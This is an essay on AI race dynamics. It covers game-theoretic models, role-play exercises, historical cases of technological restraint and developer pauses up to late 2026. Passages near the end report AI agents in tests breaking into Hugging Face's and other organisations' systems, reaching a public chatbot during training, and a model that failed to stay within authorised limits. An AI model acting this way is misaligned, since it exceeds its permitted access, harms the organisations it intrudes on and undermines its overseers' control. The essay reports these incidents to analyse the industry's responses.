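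Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed something similar in people. They paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. Participants also tended to copy an opponent who had just chosen the unsafe option. This came from exploratory analysis rather than a planned test, and a volunteer in an experiment risks much less than a company does. Still, the behaviour of participants who fell behind fits Google's hurried response to ChatGPT.

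Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In an example with invented figures, a company has a powerful system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. It won't accept a risk above 18 per cent, so it uses the weaker system. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 15 per cent, and the company switches to it, which triples the actual risk. Once the company is using the powerful system, further safety work reduces the risk.

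If fear of accidents was holding the companies back, this is a serious objection to the plans of people who joined laboratories to make AI safe without slowing it down. Habryka, for example, complained that training from human feedback removed an obstacle to releasing chatbots.

Stafford and Trager (2022) also studied an agreement in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower promises not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. Their paper, *The IAEA Solution*, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. When the rewards for being ahead are large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is medium-sized. No such offer appears in the letters OpenAI's founders exchanged.

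### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues asked when a regulator should step in. In their model, careless developers work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out all their gains and harms no one else.

A simplified calculation shows how regulation can help in some cases and hurt in others. Suppose that careless developers are v times as fast, that a setback has probability p, and that the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones share it v times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off being careful if

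p > 1 − 1/v.

But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If developers meet both types equally often, carelessness pays better whenever

p < 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, each developer does better by being careless, but all would be better off if all were careful, so a rule that forces them to be careful helps everyone. Above 78 per cent, careless developers fail so often that no rule is needed. Below 33 per cent, a rule makes developers poorer by slowing them down.

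The lower limit depends on the assumption that a setback hurts only the company responsible. That is roughly right for an embarrassing product, like Meta's short-lived science model. If a setback could also harm the public, regulation would be worthwhile even if the setback were much less likely. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why companies cut corners than for deciding when a government should let them.

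### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

A slowdown is much easier to arrange if each competitor would rather wait, provided the others do too. Grace's game had this structure when she set the chance of disaster at 50 per cent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence gives the United States and China the same choice, which it calls a trust dilemma.

Supporters of a race believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If they are right, winning is much less attractive than it looks. A country that sees itself losing might attack its rival's data centres before the work is finished. Losing control of an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be terrible. Even if the winner kept control, whoever commanded the AI would have enormous power over their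 own country.

In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q), so a country should hold back if q is above 1/9. With these numbers, an agreement could work even if inspections were fairly unreliable.

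The conclusion depends on valuing racing alone at only 2. If it were worth 12, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. Gan makes a similar assumption, valuing racing alone at 3.2 and joint restraint at 2.5, so in his model restraint has to depend on monitoring. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, and no data can settle which is right. The underlying disagreement is about whether the winner of the race would be able to enjoy the victory.

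In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The smaller W is, the less a country has to fear from letting its rival win.

The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* fits the companies of 2020 to 2023 poorly. GPT-3 offered nobody a military advantage, and a company that raced alone could expect to earn money by doing so. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because inspectors can hardly tell military systems from civilian ones. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because building it would require huge data centres that other countries could see.

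In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University model a race between two companies rather than countries. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, they always race. When it is high, they can sustain restraint but not a permanent race. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

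When restraint holds, the leading firm may pause alone even if it cares only about profit. It goes somewhat beyond the safe level, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. But it has a selfish reason to pause only if the danger to its own profits is large enough. That danger probably wasn't large enough in 2020, when nobody expected GPT-3 to ruin OpenAI. By this reasoning, the early race was close to unavoidable for firms that cared only about profit. OpenAI, however, was a charity with a written mission and had promised to consider more than profit.

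Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for longer, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Real laboratories release AI systems every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point.

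Most of these models assume that a given amount of safety work is equally productive however fast AI advances. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI models before the next replaces it, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. This gives a company a reason to slow down even when no competitor is close behind. The argument is weaker if most safety research does not need the latest AI models, or if old ones remain useful for studying new ones.

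### Playing the race out

In 2017 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began asking people to play the competitors, and their exercise became a game called Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) justifies the method by citing experiments on real conflicts, in which people who acted out the parties' roles predicted the actual decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the parties' position.

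In the later version, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, then choose up to two policies and divide their researchers and computing power among projects, some of which they may keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. Players unlock more advanced AI step by step until somebody can build a system that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

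Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually numbered eight to 12, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. Some patterns kept returning:

- When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until near the end.
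- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner.
- Governments mostly reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next.
- Teams stole research from each other in most games, and in quite a few the side that was losing attacked the side that was winning.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the final system jointly, and somebody usually broke it.

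In the role-play games, good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate. No team delayed its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on them for a living.

The rules explain part of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so the race is an assumption. The teams also have victory conditions, and a team that can reach the final technology on the last turn gains nothing by waiting, because the game then ends. Real companies have more time. OpenAI, for example, spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on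 memory and some client reports for the rest.

The governments' behaviour is probably better evidence, because the rules let them act early and they rarely did. Players representing governments could adopt only two policies per turn, and they used many of these to deal with elections, jobs or each other. This is fairly similar to how the American and British governments treated the long-term danger between 2016 and 2022.

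The games are also evidence about whether people could have foreseen the race. By the end of 2019 the organisers had run more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants each, so several hundred people may have acted out a possible future of AI before GPT-3 existed. The eight-player version from that year includes two companies, Alphabet and Tencent, and covers how companies balance risky research against profitable products and when they keep results secret.

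## Comparisons with earlier technologies

Real competitors have to guess whether they are in a race, whereas the organisers of an AI race game tell the players that they are in one. The history of earlier technologies provides evidence about how well competitors guess, and about the common claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. The physicists who first worked on uranium tried restraint and then raced, some of them within a few months.

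### The physicists' secret, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a particle that hits an atomic nucleus releases two more, those can hit two more nuclei, and so on, releasing enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action" (quoted in Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

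In December 1938 German chemists found that neutrons split uranium. A chain reaction was possible if each split released enough new neutrons, and Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep secret whether it did. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but in March 1939 he agreed to delay publishing the papers he and his colleagues at Columbia University had written. Leading British physicists supported the plan, under which authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, but editors would not print them.

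Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the agreement to withhold results. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that they would lose credit and research money if someone else published first, and they had read a news release which wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced their result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account from 1945, attributes the refusal only to one letter that had already gone to an American journal. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, which ended the agreement after about three weeks. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

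A second attempt worked better. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. No law required this, but physicists needed the journals, and Breit promised that authors would eventually get credit. According to Smyth, the arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945. A paper on plutonium submitted in January 1941 did not appear until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

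It is less clear that the secrecy slowed anyone down. Weart thinks it may have, because Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor, while German scientists wrongly rejected carbon and relied on scarce heavy water. But PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* calls the story of the German error a myth and says they chose heavy water because a Norwegian plant could supply it fairly cheaply. In the summer of 1940, a German physicist also worked out from published papers that a reactor would produce plutonium. The secrecy even alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

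### The race with Germany

In the summer of 1939, a few months after his first attempt at secrecy failed, Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Szilard's fear was reasonable, since Germans had discovered fission and Germany had many excellent physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led part of the American work, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that the Germans were as able as the Americans and had therefore made the same decision.

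The Germans had much of the same knowledge but decided differently. In the winter of 1941–42 the German army asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. PBS reports that they said a bomb was possible in principle but would take a great deal of money and could not come soon, so the army kept the work at laboratory scale. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea to June 1942, the same month as Compton's warning, when Werner Heisenberg expressed his doubts to a military delegation. The Allies were mainly wrong about the scale of the German work rather than its purpose. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that it was a weapons programme and that the team knew what it was doing.

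They learned this slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not accept this while any doubt remained.
- In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that America "had been" in a serious race with Germany.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who had inspected captured documents and laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

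Work on the atomic bomb continued because by then people had other reasons for it. American officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target by May 1943, according to IEER's *Always the target*, but the scientists did not know. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in December 1944 because its purpose had, for him, "ceased to be", as he recalls in an account published by the Nuclear Museum. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and the authorities forbade him to discuss it with his colleagues. According to his explanation in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), some of the others stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

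Without fear of Germany, America might not have paid for such a large project during the war, and the bomb might have come several years later. This is speculative, because British scientists had concluded independently in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and somebody would probably have acted on that eventually.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the economist Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American air force. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviets might have several hundred long-range missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy America's bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. Ellsberg believed he was working to prevent such an attack. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because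 he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but in 1958 his government had decided against a large build-up. Ellsberg says a secret American estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 launchers. The gap was in America's favour by either count.

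America kept building anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his defence secretary reportedly thought Congress would not accept a smaller force. The new estimate was also so secret that few people who had argued for the build-up could learn they had been wrong. The Soviet Union began a large build-up of its own in the mid-1960s, so the mistaken belief in a missile gap had helped to start an actual arms race.

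The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended America's programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders assumed that America was cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. America's decision was Bill Joy's main precedent for giving up a dangerous technology, but the Soviet response shows that a rival that cannot verify restraint may not believe in it.

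People also sometimes underestimate the competition. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years before most American officials expected it to. In each of these cases, the people involved had few facts about their rivals and relied on assumptions instead.

Like Compton, OpenAI's founders assumed that a rival with the means would also have the conviction. They were right that DeepMind wanted to build AGI, but Google, which had the means, did not bet on scale until OpenAI had. The comparison with Germany fails after 2020, because Google had a model comparable in size to GPT-3 within a year, whereas Germany never built a bomb.

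### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses.

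As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, the California conference centre where the Future of Life Institute drew up its AI principles in 2017. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside. The full pause had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued binding rules for the scientists it funded.

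The pause relied on scientists' concern for their reputations, but under the later rules a university could lose its grants if its researchers broke them. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the gene for insulin used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the resulting material. The rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

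The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is good evidence that competing scientists can stop together at short notice, but weaker evidence that they can stop for long. Nobody had a product to sell in 1974, and the scientists expected to resume their experiments. Genentech, the first major company based on the technique, was founded in April 1976, before the NIH issued its rules, and produced human insulin two years later. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

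### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories not to attempt it either. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United States still has no federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005.

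Nearly 30 years later, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. A religious sect's company claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it produced no evidence. Scientists continued related work, and in 2013 a team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers.

Those failure rates help explain the restraint on human cloning. A clinic that tried to clone people would probably cause many miscarriages and perhaps sick children, and it would have few customers, since other fertility treatments give most couples what they want. Human cloning is a counterexample to the claim that people always do whatever is technically possible, but it is weak evidence that they would hold back from a technology that would make its owners rich.

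### Research on technologies left alone

AI Impacts has looked for stronger tests. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held off because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from three of them:

- Putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments.
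- Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Each case involved people who could refuse approval and had little to gain by granting it. Regulators are blamed for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something useful. Limiting use also slowed development, since engineers who build few reactors do not learn to build them cheaply. Scientists were especially influential early on. After a journal editor broke the taboo on studying ways to cool the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

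AI Impacts admits that these cases have a large weakness, because society would have gained far more than any one company. Pfizer, for example, could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month sooner. If no one could have captured the trillions of dollars at stake, then no one was really giving up that much by holding back.

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and technology, points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built. They may also conclude too quickly that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

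It is also possible to overstate the role of choice. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but batteries were also much worse than petrol. He has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need further study. He is also cautious about AI. In August 2022, he wrote that developers had found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, that one institution controlled, or that the public disliked. By then, OpenAI had been earning money from GPT-3 for two years by selling access to it.

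### How AI compares

| Case | Number of actors | Cost of entry | Visibility | Commercial reward | Existing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–40 | A few laboratories in several countries | Low for experiments, huge for a bomb | Low once publication stopped | Distant | None |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Many university laboratories | Low | Low, but scientists wanted to publish | Large, but years away | None, then the NIH |
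| Human cloning, since 1997 | A few skilled teams and clinics | Moderate | High once a child is born | Small | Fertility regulators and criminal law in many countries |
| Cooling the planet, since 2006 | Large countries and organisations | $1–10 billion a year | High | Mostly shared by everyone | None dedicated to it |
| Nuclear power, since the 1960s | Governments and utilities | Billions per plant | Very high | Substantial, but partly shared | Strong |
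| Large AI models, 2020–22 | About ten developers | About $5 million in computing for GPT-3's final training run, or $49 million with trial runs and experiments; then falling fast | Data centres visible, their purpose less so | Large, quick and private | None dedicated to them |

AI in 2020 had few developers and expensive equipment, which made restraint easier than it was for recombinant DNA. The main difference, though, is that a company that scaled up a language model could sell it within weeks and keep the money. Nuclear power is the most encouraging comparison, because utilities also stood to profit and regulators still stopped many plants. But an inspector can recognise a reactor under construction, while a data centre training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts notes. Stopping most nuclear plants also prevents most of the danger, whereas a single AI system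 might be enough to cause a disaster.

These conditions can change. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that as chips spread and methods improve, governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, perhaps without noticing when it happens.

### Analogies chosen to fit

People arguably choose whichever comparison supports what they already believe. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist criticises those who think AI is unstoppable for comparing its critics to hand weavers resisting mechanical looms. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) uses aviation, biotechnology and the internet to argue against hasty or extreme rules. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) lists books about governing technology that variously rely on the space race, in vitro fertilisation, atomic energy and a thousand years of economic history.

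Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from America's failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they treat it both as a warning against plans that lock in one country's lead and as proof that governments will briefly consider radical ideas.

The objection is a good reason not to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies people might have held back, so 160 cases of possible restraint could be a large share or a tiny one. But one good counterexample, however carefully chosen, still refutes a claim that something always happens. The missile gap shows that even a well-funded intelligence service can be badly wrong about whether there is a race, and nuclear power in Italy shows that a country can give up a profitable technology that its neighbours use.

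The cases also show a similar pattern of enforcement, although people chose them for different purposes. Restraint lasted longest where somebody controlled something every competitor needed, such as space in a journal, a research grant or a licence to build. In 2020 no journal or public funder had that power over the AI companies, which published their own papers and raised their own money, but nearly all of the companies depended on advanced chips from a very small number of suppliers. The American government used that dependence in October 2022, when it restricted chip sales to China, but it did so to stay ahead in the race.

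## What happened when one developer held back

Nobody outside the AI companies had the power to slow them down, but the companies sometimes held back on their own. These episodes are rough natural experiments, because outsiders can see what rivals did in the meantime. There have been only about ten, and other things changed during each, so they support cautious conclusions at best.

A developer that holds back may delay when a capability first exists anywhere, make its rivals faster or slower, or change how careful they are. Each of these effects can occur without the others. To delay the capability, the developer has to delay the work itself. Keeping a finished model private does not delay it, because the model already exists.

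### Models kept private, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use the model to produce convincing fake news and spam. Instead it released a version about a twelfth of the size and watched what happened. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

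Others built large language models before the nine months were over. In August Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion numbers. The same month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published their own copy of the full GPT-2, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had withheld the model's numbers, which were fairly cheap to reproduce, but it had published its discovery that a larger model wrote much better, which was more useful to a competitor.

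The staged release made at least one person more careful. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He thought researchers should get used to holding work back before they made something dangerous. A year later he helped found EleutherAI, whose volunteers set out to reproduce GPT-3.

Google held back for longer. It presented its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but, apart from limited demonstrations, did not let the public use it until March 2023, under the name Bard. CNBC reported that in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation.

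Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT came out. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Google's restraint had delayed only its own product, and the company ended up rushing anyway.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. If Anthropic had released Claude to everyone in August 2022, it might have started the rush that ChatGPT started in November, so holding back may have delayed the rush by about three months. The delay could not have been much longer, because OpenAI was nearly ready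 to release its own chatbot to the public.

Anthropic's decision to hold back may even have made OpenAI move faster, the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic were one reason OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT. Anthropic had not told OpenAI that it was holding back, so OpenAI prepared for a launch it expected soon.

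### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly.

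No frontier developer agreed. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI was doing part of what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons and without promising to continue. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic was trying that spring to raise money for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and claimed in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

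The companies kept training models in 2023, but none released one clearly better than GPT-4 before the proposed six-month pause would have ended in September. Someone who looked only at releases might conclude that they had complied. Later claims of restraint could mislead in the same way, since training takes months and outsiders see only the result.

The signatories had asked everyone to pause, which avoided the problem of one company falling behind but let each company wait for the others. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any action. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, so the public alarm of that spring may have improved safety practice a little without slowing development.

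### Anthropic's promise and its Mythos models

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did, with an exception for emergencies. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

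The change follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a company can use its lead to work on safety. But it also means Anthropic has promised to do the least when the race is close, which is when haste is most dangerous. OpenAI's charter had a similar weakness.

The same month, Anthropic had its first models in a more capable class, which it calls Mythos. They were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, for work on cyber defence, and did not release the models generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote in October that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

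The four-month hold gave defenders a chance to repair software before most attackers could use the models. It did not postpone the dangerous capability, which existed from February, but the benefit to defenders does not depend on slowing anyone down. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, however, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software faults. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the Mythos models and four months after it made them generally available. Nobody outside GLM-5.3's developer knows how much the model learned from Anthropic's models, so it is impossible to say whether it would have reached that level sooner if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

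### The employees' statement and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them eventually signed. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down.

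The signatories included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Few of the people in charge had signed the 2023 letter. The employees asked for less than the 2023 signatories had. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, such as ways of checking what each company is doing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, by then at the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

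OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, and both paused some training that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the statement directly caused the pauses. This is doubtful, because the companies had a more urgent reason to pause. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic found that its models had also broken into other organisations during tests. One commentator quoted by Fortune hoped that next time the companies would pause before "any absurd loss of control events".

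OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. Brockman later said OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The company was clearly giving something up, but it was also fixing a fault that could have driven away customers and provoked regulators, so a careful company that cared only about profit might have done much the same.

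In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, links this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

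The developer's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost that is a weak source for anything but the dates. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint.

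This shows that nobody visibly slowed down to match OpenAI, a problem Altman and Brockman complained of in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the September pause had "a real competitive cost", which they had accepted without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. These events do not show that OpenAI's rivals sped up to exploit its pause. Companies prepare a model for months before releasing it, so Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before it knew about the pause.

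### Six weeks in late 2026

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and America would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

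On 30 November he went further. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several other measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, which delayed some launches.
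- It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This distinguishes the delay from OpenAI's pauses and makes it perhaps the clearest case of unilateral restraint so far. Because it delays training, it could also postpone the development of a capability, unlike the earlier decisions to withhold finished models.

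Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so the eventual model may be better than the one it would have started in November.

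Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that, according to his group's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is this small mainly because research continues while the training run waits.

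He thinks a waiting period after each model is more promising. If a company cannot use a new model to help build the next one for a while, it loses some time with every generation instead of only once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland's median estimates are:

| Waiting period after each model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
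|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as in Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates depend on his group's forecasts of how AI will automate research, which he acknowledges are very uncertain. But his main point, that delaying one training run is different from delaying a company's progress, does not depend on the exact numbers.

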